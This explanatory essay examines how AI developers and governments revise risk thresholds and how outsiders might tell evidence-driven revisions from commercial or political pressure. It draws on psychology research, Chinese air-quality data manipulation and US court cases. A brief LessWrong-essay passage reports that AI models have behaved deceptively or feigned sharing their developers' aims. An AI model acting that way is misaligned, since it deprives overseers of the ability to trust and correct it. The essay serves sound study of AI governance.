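# When AI risk thresholds change: telling new evidence from commercial and political pressure

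## What is an AI risk threshold, and what can be changed about it?

An AI risk threshold is a stated level of capability, computing power or risk at which stricter safeguards or rules apply. AI companies set them in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Governments set them in export controls and statutes. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first company frameworks in late 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation non-profit METR. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, and all twelve contained provisions for revising the framework.

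Developers and governments do revise their AI risk thresholds, and outsiders have trouble telling why. An organisation may have learned something about the danger. It may also have had a launch date to meet, a competitor to match or a trade deal to close. The question is harder than the word "threshold" suggests, because a threshold is one part of a longer rule and the other parts change too.

### The if-then rule

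Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place, and delays release or further development until it does. In the paper's example, the capability is coaching an attacker who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist training, to a substantial chance (say, better than one in ten) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, since anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals.

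Part of the appeal is political. People who expect such a model next year and people who think it will never arrive can accept the same rule, because the rule requires little more than testing until a model comes near the threshold.

Company policies, export rules and laws all use this form. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, the company must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model. Under US export rules, if a chip's processing performance passes a set figure, the seller needs a licence to ship it to China. Under the EU's AI Act, if a developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer takes on extra duties.

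Company frameworks usually add a further step. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two thresholds, applied in sequence. The first, a capability threshold, is the point at which a model could enable extreme harm without added safeguards. The second is a judgement on whether the model, with its safeguards, is safe enough to release or train further.

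### Five things that can move

The definition is the most visible part of a threshold. OpenAI's wording on biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools a novice could already use in 2021. Changing 2021 to 2025 would alter only one digit but raise the threshold a good deal, because a new model adds less to the chatbots of 2025 than to the search engines of 2021.

The test for whether a model has reached the threshold can also change. No one can run the experiment that the definition describes, which would mean giving novices a laboratory and asking them to build a weapon, so developers use stand-ins. The Carnegie Endowment ranks these from the most expensive to the most practical: laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, questions taken from real conversations between novices and experts, and plain question sets about biology. Most tests in use are easier than the real task,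 so a model that fails them is probably safe, but passing them doesn't show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, calls such tests "proxies" and fixes their scores in advance, but both the proxies and the scores are choices that can be revised later.

The safeguard is the "then" half of the rule. A company can weaken it, strengthen it, or leave it unspecified for now. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, named no safeguards for Critical, the level above High. The company would instead halt further development until it had specified some.

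A risk determination is the finding that a particular model, chip or supplier is above or below the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same finding. Company practice is looser. OpenAI describes its finding as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and adds that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was. If a company stopped taking this precaution without announcing it, its findings would change even though the wording of the threshold stayed the same.

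OpenAI's Astra model is a recent case in which the finding changed. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack capability. By 1 September, after further evaluations, it had concluded that Astra does meet that level, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. The finding triggered the "then" half of OpenAI's rule, which the company had left unwritten in 2025, so it had to work out what Critical safeguards should be when it already had a valuable model. Defenders can argue that safeguards designed around a real model may fit better than safeguards guessed at a year earlier, while critics can point out that the company by then knows exactly what each safeguard will cost.

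The last element is the rule on who decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. By contrast, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that in American aviation the regulator, not manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

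A hypothetical example shows how changing one of these parts can have the same effect as changing another. Suppose a company has finished a model named Heron. The company's rule covers any model that helps a novice make a known pathogen. It tests for this with 100 laboratory questions, and a model that answers at least 60 per cent correctly is over the threshold. A model over the threshold needs filters that withstand two weeks of attack by experts, and a safety committee can block its release. Heron scores 64, the experts break its filters in three days, and the committee blocks its release. The company now makes one change.

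| Part revised | Before | After | Why Heron ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Helps a novice make a known pathogen | Helps a novice more than models already on sale do | A rival's model does as well |
| Test | 60 per cent counts as over | 70 per cent counts as over | Heron has 64 |
| Safeguard | Filters withstand two weeks of expert attack | Staff monitor accounts and ban abusers | Monitoring already runs |
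| Finding | All 100 questions count | The committee strikes out 12 questions that had leaked onto the web, all of which Heron answered correctly | 52 of 88 is 59 per cent |
| Who decides | The committee can block release | The committee advises and the chief executive decides | The chief executive approves |

Heron is the same model in every row, and it reaches the same customers. A reader who compares the old and new wording of the threshold would catch only the change in the first row, because the pass mark may be recorded in a technical appendix and the leaked questions in an internal memo. Knowing where the change was made doesn't reveal the motive either, since each row has a respectable defence. For example, leaked questions do inflate scores, and Carnegie Endowment warns that a model may appear dangerous when it has only memorised similar tasks.

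### Three kinds of revision

A revision is evidence-driven if the organisation would have made it on the same evidence even if nobody stood to gain or lose from it. A revision is motivated if the organisation would not have made it without a commercial or political interest in the result. A revision is strategic if the organisation openly justifies it by what competitors or rival states do, rather than by new evidence about the danger.

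The first two definitions are awkward to apply because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Removing the 12 leaked questions is an evidence-driven revision if the company routinely checks its tests for leaks and would have removed them even with no launch waiting. It is a motivated revision if nobody would have looked for leaks had Heron scored 58. The leaks are real in both cases, so a motivated revision can rest on true facts and even be correct, and an outsider can't determine which kind of revision it is just by verifying the facts. A revision can also have both causes, as when evidence makes a change defensible and a deadline determines that it happens this month. The public record often doesn't show which mattered more.

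Strategic revisions are easier to spot because the organisation announces the reason, sometimes years ahead. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2024 that early voluntary commitments could contain "escape clauses" that apply if a developer outside the commitments comes close to building more capable models. Several companies have similar clauses. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google stated in its framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, and Anthropic's policy at the time let the company reconsider its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI may lower its requirements after a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, but only if it confirms that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more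 protective than the rival.

Developers can cite their rivals in two kinds of argument about a threshold. The first is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by models available from others. An example is "Equally capable models are already on sale, so ours adds little danger", which evidence can support or refute. The second is about competition. "Our rivals will not wait, so waiting only puts us behind" does not show that the model is less dangerous. Even when a claim about marginal risk is true, the total risk can grow a lot without anyone crossing a threshold if, for example, ten developers each add a small amount and each measures only its own addition against the latest baseline. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

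### How much risk to accept

Capability thresholds stand in for how much risk developers will accept, which they seldom write down. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which state how much risk would be too much. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use them to help set capability thresholds and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

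Older industries do set numerical risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, which says that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

Evidence alone can change an estimate of risk, but not the limit on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the best estimate is that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a mass-casualty attack. Better experiments might lower that estimate to 1 in a million, and a model that used to fail a fixed limit would then pass it. But no experiment could show that 1 in 100,000 is acceptable. That depends on how people weigh a small chance of many deaths against benefits such as faster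 drug discovery, and on who bears the risk and who gets the drugs. Evidence about benefits, such as a finding that the model speeds up vaccine research, also belongs in the decision, but people still have to choose how much benefit from vaccines would offset a given chance of catastrophe.

OpenAI's two documents show how widely the level of harm covered can vary. The Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and describes this as a deliberately high bar. The Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The levels differ because the documents serve different purposes, each with its own view of which harms should count, and not because the company discovered new evidence.

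In the March 2025 edition of its survey, METR noted that no consensus exists on what an "acceptable level" of risk is. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define one, and Frontier Model Forum, speaking for the developers, accepts that the question needs public debate and goes beyond technical considerations. Most frameworks don't put a number on acceptable risk, which makes changes hard to interpret. A company that rewords a capability threshold may have learned from evidence that the capability is less dangerous than it feared, or may simply have decided to tolerate more danger, and the new wording can be the same in both cases.

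### Why revision is normal, and who gains from it

The early thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and expected that many of that year's tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Tests become outdated quickly because models come to answer every question correctly, the questions leak into training data, and new ways of prompting or equipping a model reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. OpenAI gave similar reasons for updating its framework in 2025. It said that it was releasing models more often and needed evaluations that could keep pace, that stronger models would need safeguards where earlier ones had been safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, and that a year of practice had clarified which risks to prioritize.

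A framework that never changed would therefore be a bad sign too. The Frontier Model Forum objects to standards fixed at one date because real threats shift, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, and because one developer would struggle to maintain such a standard while others ignored it. The first reason holds no matter who gives it, but the second is strategic and comes from the companies that the standard would bind. A framework may also stay the same because nobody compares it with experience, because its thresholds are too high to affect anything, or because the organisation adjusts the tests and findings instead, where fewer people look.

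Expectations can drift even when nobody has written them down. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a rule from 2020 under which developers pause once an AI system behaves deceptively or pretends to share its developers' aims. According to the essay, AI models have since done such things or come close, so companies should pause now. Nobody agreed to that rule, so nobody broke it, and it might have been a crude early guess that deserved revision. When a threshold is written down, people can at least compare the old version with the new one.

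Companies have a clear interest in looser rules, since precautions can slow training and use computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training on the company's latest models, an indefinite hold on its largest planned run of that kind, and monitoring that uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Such measures affect investors indirectly, by delaying releases and revenue. Interests also differ within governments. A commerce ministry may want chip sales that a defence ministry wants to stop, and a negotiator may want to trade the restriction away for something else.

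Tighter rules also benefit some people and companies. A company with a large safety staff can afford requirements that would put a smaller rival out of business, and customers can learn how capable its model is from a public finding that the model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Evaluators get more work from stricter testing. Critics, including advocacy groups and academics who warned of the danger early, gain attention, funding and some vindication when a threshold tightens. They also gain when a company loosens one, because they can call it a broken promise.

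## How would a revision driven by evidence look different from one driven by pressure?

The people who changed a company's threshold may honestly explain why and still be wrong, because people often can't tell how much their interests have shaped their conclusions.

### Why sincerity is not enough

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews psychological research and distinguishes accuracy goals, where people want the right conclusion whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want a particular one. People with a directional goal can't believe just anything. They try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they often accept the unwelcome answer. Their goal affects which facts and rules come to mind as they search. They don't notice this, so they feel objective, even though they might have justified the opposite conclusion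 just as sincerely if they had had a different goal.

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich says that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they would like to be true, and a little support is enough. When they dislike a claim, they ask "Must I believe this?" and search for a flaw. In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) asked 44 Cornell students to test the rule that everyone in a study who had a certain emotional temperament had died early. Each of four cards represented a person, with temperament on one side and early or late death on the other, and the students had to choose the two cards that would test the rule. Most people overlook the card for the person who died late, although the rule is false if that person had the temperament. The rule threatened students who had the temperament themselves, and 46 per cent of them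 chose correctly, compared with only 10 per cent of the students it did not threaten.

The threatened students reasoned better, so motivated revisions can be hard to criticise. Staff who wanted to launch Heron, the invented model that scored 64 against a limit of 60, may have done careful work and found real leaks in the test. But if Heron had passed, nobody would have had the same reason to look for faults that made its score too low.

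Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the audited company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29 per cent of the time and the second group 21 per cent, although no real client or fee was involved. In further experiments, volunteers advised a buyer or seller and then gave a private valuation, with a cash bonus for coming close to the valuation of a panel of experts. These private valuations still favoured the side they had advised, which suggests that the volunteers believed them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor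 Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the process by which professionals become compromised without noticing.

Not every interest has this effect. *Belief updating* tested whether people respond more to good news than to bad in a purely financial setting and found no such asymmetry. On average, participants updated about as much as probability theory requires. An outsider therefore can't infer bias just from the fact that a company stood to gain. But the auditors' cases were deliberately ambiguous, and Kunda's account implies that wanting a particular conclusion can affect judgement more when the evidence is ambiguous. Judgements about AI thresholds, which rest on stand-in tests, are often ambiguous too.

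The people who make a motivated revision may sincerely believe their explanation for it. Internal messages that show this belief would rule out a pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one, but they would not show that these people would have reached the same view with nothing at stake.

### How much a test result is worth

An outsider can compare a revision with those that evidence and pressure usually produce. Six tests help with this, covering new evidence, fit, symmetry, cost, timing and direction.

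Failing a test counts against a revision only if pressure-driven revisions fail it more often than evidence-driven ones do. Suppose 80 per cent of pressure-driven revisions fail a test, and 40 per cent of evidence-driven ones do. A failure then doubles the odds that the revision was pressure-driven, for example from even (50 per cent) to two to one (67 per cent). If both kinds failed equally often, a failure would leave the odds unchanged, however bad it looked. Nobody has measured these rates for AI thresholds, so the figures must be assumed, but such calculations still show which tests could separate the two kinds of revision well and which could not.

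### The new-evidence test

A reader applying the new-evidence test compares when the organisation set the old threshold with when it learned of the evidence it now cites for changing it. Suppose Heron's developer set its limit of 60 in January. In June, a laboratory trial shows that novices using a model that scores 65 do no better than novices using a search engine. A revision in July that cites the trial passes. A revision that cites the general imprecision of such tests fails, because everyone knew about that in January. A strategic revision that cites only a rival's launch also fails.

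So much research is published about AI risk that an organisation looking for a reason to change a threshold can usually find a recent study to support it. A competent company under pressure would therefore be able to cite new research about as often as one that was following the evidence.

Changing a threshold without presenting new evidence suggests pressure, though it can have innocent explanations. The company may have found a mistake in its original reasoning, which justifies a change even without new evidence. It may also be withholding the details of a biological experiment because publishing them would help an attacker.

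### The fit test

The fit test is whether the change goes further than the evidence supports. The June trial might justify raising the limit to 65 for the kind of pathogen the novices worked with. It would not justify raising it to 75, applying the new limit to chemical weapons, or taking away the safety committee's power to block a release. When a revision goes further than the evidence cited for it, the excess needs another explanation, which may be that someone had an interest in the result.

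Honest people also misjudge how much to change their minds. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A company with no stake in the answer might therefore loosen a threshold too far after one small reassuring study. It might also change the threshold too little after a decisive one, which an outsider could mistake for reluctance. Overreaction is most suspicious when it happens with welcome evidence but not with equally weak unwelcome evidence.

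A framework's structure can force a revision to fit its evidence poorly. If a company recognises only two levels of danger, it can't move a model by half a level. A revision driven by pressure can also fit its evidence perfectly. Heron's developer removed the 12 questions that had leaked and no others.

### The symmetry test

The symmetry test is whether equally strong evidence pointing the other way would also have changed the threshold. This test comes closest to the definition of a motivated revision. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so outsiders have to look at substitutes, such as how the organisation treated unwelcome evidence in the past or whether it wrote down a standard of proof before it had results. If records showed that Heron's developer searched for faulty questions in the same way after low scores as after high ones, that would suggest symmetry. It would suggest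 bias if the developer had loosened a threshold after one reassuring study but required two replications before acting on an alarming study of similar quality.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, ran a clean version of this test on individuals. Participants answered a factual question on a subject such as crime or immigration by giving their median, the figure they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them that the truth was above or below that figure. Since they considered both messages equally likely to be true, neither gave them a reason to trust the source more or less. Yet they tended to trust the messages that suited their politics. A company could do something similar by recording how reliable it considers a test before it sees the score. It fails this check if its opinion of the test then falls only after bad scores.

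Without a design of this kind, the symmetry test can fail completely. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) analyses a standard model in which people want to be accurate but also want to reach a certain conclusion. For every such person, there is an unbiased person with different starting beliefs who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. A company that dismisses an alarming result may have an interest in doing so, or it may have honestly believed from the start that most such results are false alarms. Outsiders can't tell which by watching how it responds to further results unless they also know what it believed at the start.

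If missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm, an organisation should accept weaker evidence for tightening a threshold than for loosening it. Accepting weaker evidence for loosening is much harder to defend on these grounds. Outsiders can fairly compare the organisation's conduct with the evidence standards it announced in advance.

### The cost test

If a company's revision forces it to delay a launch or turn away customers, it is hard to suspect the company of making the change for money. A revision therefore passes the cost test if it made the organisation give up something it would rather have kept. A developer that tightens its filters and loses sales passes, while one that relaxes them and launches a month later fails.

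Even when evidence justifies loosening a threshold, the change nearly always fails this test, because safeguards cost money. If a company had overestimated a danger, dropping the safeguard would be both correct and profitable. Failing the test is therefore little evidence of pressure in the cases where outsiders are most suspicious, and the test is more useful for clearing a revision of suspicion than for showing that pressure drove it.

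A revision that burdens the company can still be a response to pressure. A strict rule can burden a large company but burden its smaller rivals much more, which can give the large company an advantage. A company may also tighten a rule against its own interests because of a newspaper scandal or a threatened law. To answer a suspicion about motive, the revision has to hurt the particular interest that outsiders suspect. A revision that annoys the engineers but pleases the sales department does not answer a charge of commercial motive.

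### The timing test

People often suspect a revision because of its date, such as when a company loosens a threshold three weeks before launching a model that would have crossed the old one. This timing is weaker evidence of pressure if the company launches models often, because any revision is then likely to fall shortly before a launch.

If a company has four evenly spaced launches a year, a revision could be called badly timed when it comes in the 30 days before one of them. Those periods cover 120 of the year's 365 days, so a revision whose date had nothing to do with launches would be badly timed about 33 per cent of the time. A revision driven by pressure would be badly timed at most 100 per cent of the time, so bad timing can raise the odds that pressure drove the revision at most about threefold (100/33). Someone who initially saw a one-in-three chance of this, which is odds of one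 to two, would move to odds of at most three to two, or a 60 per cent chance.

| Launches a year | Share of the year within 30 days before a launch | Most that one badly timed revision can multiply the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12 |
| 2 | 16% | 6 |
| 4 | 33% | 3 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.5 |
| 12 | 99% | 1.01 |

With monthly launches almost every day of the year comes shortly before a launch, and the test has almost no power.

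These are upper limits, and the real figures are probably lower. Companies test a model most heavily when it is nearly finished, so genuine evidence about thresholds also tends to arrive shortly before a launch. If 60 per cent of evidence-driven revisions at the four-launch company fell in those 30-day periods, that timing could multiply the odds of pressure by no more than 1.7. Publication dates can also mislead, because a company may have decided on a change in March but published it in June with a new model, as it does with all its changes.

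The test is stronger when outsiders know which launches the old threshold would have affected. If only one of the four models would have crossed it, only the 30 days before that launch matter, and the most that one badly timed revision can multiply the odds by rises from three to 12. To narrow the period, outsiders need the evaluation scores, including those for models that passed comfortably. Several badly timed revisions are also stronger evidence than one. If the four-launch company made three revisions and all were badly timed, together they could multiply the odds by up to 27 if the company decided on each separately, but not if all three appeared in one new edition of its framework.

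Good timing clears nobody. A company that expects critics to check the calendar can make the change two months earlier.

### The direction test

The direction test applies to a series of revisions. If an organisation repeatedly loosens its thresholds, and outsiders can predict that the next revision will loosen them too, something other than evidence may be driving the changes. This is because rational people can't expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a known direction on average.

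Suppose a company estimates a 30 per cent probability that its models give novices real help with a pathogen, and is awaiting the results of a trial. A bad result would raise the estimate to 60 per cent, and a reassuring one would lower it to 20. The company thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of a bad result. Its average estimate after the trial is then 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30 per cent, the same as its current estimate. If it expected to average 25 per cent after the trial, its estimate should already be 25 per cent. Mathematicians call a sequence a martingale when the expected next value always equals the current one.

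Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this property to show that, for a rational believer, expected movement in beliefs equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 per cent and zero when a person is sure.

In the trial, a bad result moves the estimate by 0.3, which is 0.09 when squared, and a reassuring one moves it by 0.1, or 0.01 when squared. Expected movement is therefore 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03. Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and becomes 0.24 after a bad result or 0.16 after a reassuring one. The probability-weighted average of those two is 0.18, so the expected reduction in uncertainty is also 0.03.

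People who repeatedly change their minds by a lot in response to evidence should end up more certain. If a company goes from "probably safe" to "probably dangerous" and back several times and is still as unsure as ever, it has probably been reacting to something besides evidence, or overreacting to the evidence it had. Augenblick and Rabin tested this on forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than 3,000 people, and found that the forecasts moved about 20 per cent more than the reduction in uncertainty justified.

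This result is hard to apply to AI thresholds. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. A change of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so an outsider would need 75 such changes. Companies also rarely publish probabilities. A pass mark that rises from 60 to 70 can't be used instead, because without a known scale nobody can tell whether ten points is a large change. Augenblick and Rabin also note that other tests are better at detecting a steady drift to one side.

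If forecasters use everything they know, each revision should be unrelated to the one before. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) checked forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests found that revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones. Pressure need not cause this pattern. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 adjustments to forecasts and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a way that suggested a dislike of large, sudden changes. A safety team could likewise loosen a threshold in four small steps to avoid admitting one big mistake.

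The usual argument from direction relies on a simple count. Suppose a company has revised its thresholds seven times and loosened them every time. If each revision was independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of seven loosenings would be 1 in 128, which looks like strong evidence of a motive.

The assumption that both directions were equally likely is weak. Rational beliefs don't change in a predictable direction, but a threshold may include a safety margin, and margins should shrink as people learn more. Say a company thinks that models become dangerous somewhere between 40 and 80 on its test, with 60 as the best guess, so it sensibly sets the threshold at 45. Two years of experiments narrow the range to between 55 and 65, and the company moves the threshold to 56. It has loosened the rule by 11 points without changing its best guess.

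If thresholds set cautiously in this way loosen in 80 per cent of revisions, the probability that all seven revisions loosen them is 21 per cent. If a company acting from commercial motives would loosen them 90 per cent of the time, that probability is 48 per cent. The run of seven therefore multiplies the odds of a commercial motive by only 2.3, compared with 61 under the coin-toss assumption that loosening and tightening are equally likely. So the run is strong evidence of a commercial motive only if the first thresholds were not deliberately cautious. A company's claim that they were cautious is more credible if it said so when it set them. The claim is weaker if the company first makes it when it wants to loosen a threshold, or if the threshold has moved past the company's original best guess.

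Even an estimate with no safety margin can fall many times in a row. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month of a serious AI-assisted attack, and a company estimates the chance of at least one within the year. Its estimate starts at 46 per cent, should fall to 43 per cent after one quiet month, and should keep falling with each further quiet month. An attack would raise it to 100 per cent. The likely small falls balance the unlikely large rise, so the company is behaving rationally, yet there is a 54 per cent chance that its estimate falls in all twelve months. A run of small loosenings is less suspicious if the same company would tighten sharply after bad news, so an outsider still needs the symmetry test.

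Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, proves a more general limit. Suppose an observer sees people's beliefs before and after they receive evidence but doesn't know what evidence they expected. If there are finitely many possibilities and the people ruled none out at the start, any pattern of later beliefs is consistent with rational updating. A company whose estimates of danger always fall may have expected worse results than it got every time. That explanation becomes less believable with repetition, but rejecting it requires a judgement about which expectations were reasonable, and we can't make that judgement from a record of belief changes alone.

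The counting can also be biased, because someone has to decide which changes matter, whether a rewritten safeguard is looser or tighter, and whether seven edits published on one day are seven revisions or one. Critics, too, want to reach particular conclusions, and that can affect how they make these judgments.

### Bunching just under a limit

Outsiders can sometimes learn more from many results than from any single revision. If people have a reason to keep results under a limit and some freedom in how they produce them, results may pile up just below the limit, a pattern economists call bunching.

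*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) looked for signs of manipulation in Chinese air-quality data. Chinese cities reported their own pollution figures, and the central government judged local officials partly by the number of "blue-sky days", when the air pollution index was below 100. From 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitoring earned full marks for air quality if more than 85 per cent of its days qualified. An official whose city was just over the limit therefore had a reason to report a slightly lower number.

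Ghanem and Zhang obtained daily pollution figures for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. For each city, they estimated how common readings were just below and just above the limit. Weather affects pollution, so no city can control its air precisely, and the frequency of honest readings should change gradually across the limit. A sudden drop there is a warning sign. For PM10, the small particles responsible for about 74 per cent of days over the limit, 61 cities showed such a drop, or 55 per cent of the sample, when only about 5 per cent would be expected by chance. Ghanem and Zhang found no comparable pattern when they repeated the test at two artificial limits that carried no reward.

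A cluster of results under a limit does not by itself show manipulation. Some cities met their targets by shutting factories for a few days, which did clean the air. Closures can bring many days below the limit, but readings would still scatter across it, so closures should produce a smooth cluster rather than a sharp edge. Looking for a sharp edge would also miss a city that cheated by subtracting the same amount from every reading, because that would shift the whole pattern without creating an edge.

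Later research supported the suspicion. When the government automated the reporting of readings, it did not change the equipment that measured PM10. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings immediately before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about a third of the new average, while satellite measurements showed no jump. Misreporting near the limit may have been fairly modest in any one place. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution Data* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that Beijing manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of its reported blue-sky days each year.

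One loophole resembles the leaked questions in the Heron example. The rules required only 12 hours of valid PM10 readings a day, so a city could discard its worst hours and blame faulty equipment. Because equipment does fail, an inspector looking at one day could hardly object, and the pattern appeared only across thousands of days.

AI developers produce far fewer results than the Chinese cities, which each had up to ten years of daily readings, or about 3,650. If twelve developers each tested four models a year on five dangerous capabilities, they would produce 240 scores, and if a tenth of those fell close to a limit, an analyst would have 24. Pooling several years would help, provided that developers reported each score as a distance from a limit fixed before testing. The data would also have to include unreleased models, early versions, repeated runs and the scores before anyone removed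 questions. Published scores for released models would bunch below the limits even if every developer were honest, because models over the limit would be missing.

The method would not work for findings that rest on an overall judgement, because these have no number that could fall just under a limit. It also assumes that developers cannot control scores precisely, but they may be able to. If the limit is 60, a developer can remove some biology from a model's training data, test the model, find a score of 62, remove a little more and stop at 59. The model is less capable and nobody has falsified anything, but scores produced this way would still cluster just below 60.

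## How do courts decide whether an official reason is the real one?

When a US government agency changes a rule, the people affected can usually challenge the change in federal court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". They ask whether the agency gave a sensible reason and, on rare occasions, whether it gave the real one, not whether they would have made the same choice. Unlike other outsiders, judges can order the agency to hand over its files. Congress has exempted export-control decisions, including those on AI chips, from most of this review.

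### Four cases on changing course

In 1977, the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to start fitting airbags or automatic seat belts in the 1982 model year. Its traffic safety agency estimated that these would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, with a new president in office and the car industry in trouble, the agency withdrew the order. It had expected about 60 per cent of new cars to have airbags, but manufacturers now planned to fit automatic belts in almost all of them, and passengers could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency said it could no longer be confident that the order would save many lives.

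The manufacturers' plans were new evidence, but in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court found that they did not justify dropping the whole rule. The agency could have required airbags instead of allowing detachable belts, and it never explained why it hadn't. It also overlooked the possibility that people who don't bother to buckle an ordinary belt may not bother to detach an automatic one. The Court held that an agency needs a reasoned explanation for withdrawing a rule as well as for adopting one. The explanation fails if, for instance, it ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts the agency's own evidence.

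In a partial dissent by William Rehnquist, four of the nine justices added that the agency's change of view seemed related to the election. They saw nothing wrong with that because a new administration may weigh costs and benefits differently.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned swearing on television. For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not treated a single passing expletive as indecent. It changed this policy in 2004 and then applied the new one to two awards shows that Fox had broadcast earlier. The broadcasters argued that an agency should need a stronger justification for changing a policy than for setting one. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not show that these are better than the reasons for the old one. It owes a more detailed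 explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

The FCC had no study showing that stray expletives harm children. The majority did not require one, since nobody could deliberately expose some children to indecent broadcasts and shield others from all of them. Experiments on whether AI helps novices build weapons face a similar obstacle, so a court following *Fox* might well let an agency change an AI threshold on expert judgement alone. Under the majority's rule, an agency can change its policy without having learned anything new. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought that agencies should also have to answer the question "Why did you change?"

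The part of *Fox* about earlier findings matters more for AI thresholds. Suppose an agency finds that models above a certain test score help novices make pathogens, and a year later it raises the permitted score. If it now believes those models are harmless, it has to explain what was wrong with the earlier finding. If it still believes the finding but has decided to accept more risk, it has to say so and give a good reason.

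In the 2019 case *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the stated reason was false. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since shortly after taking office. His staff had looked for a department willing to request it, and had asked immigration officials before the Justice Department agreed. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of supplying the data, the Justice Department declined.

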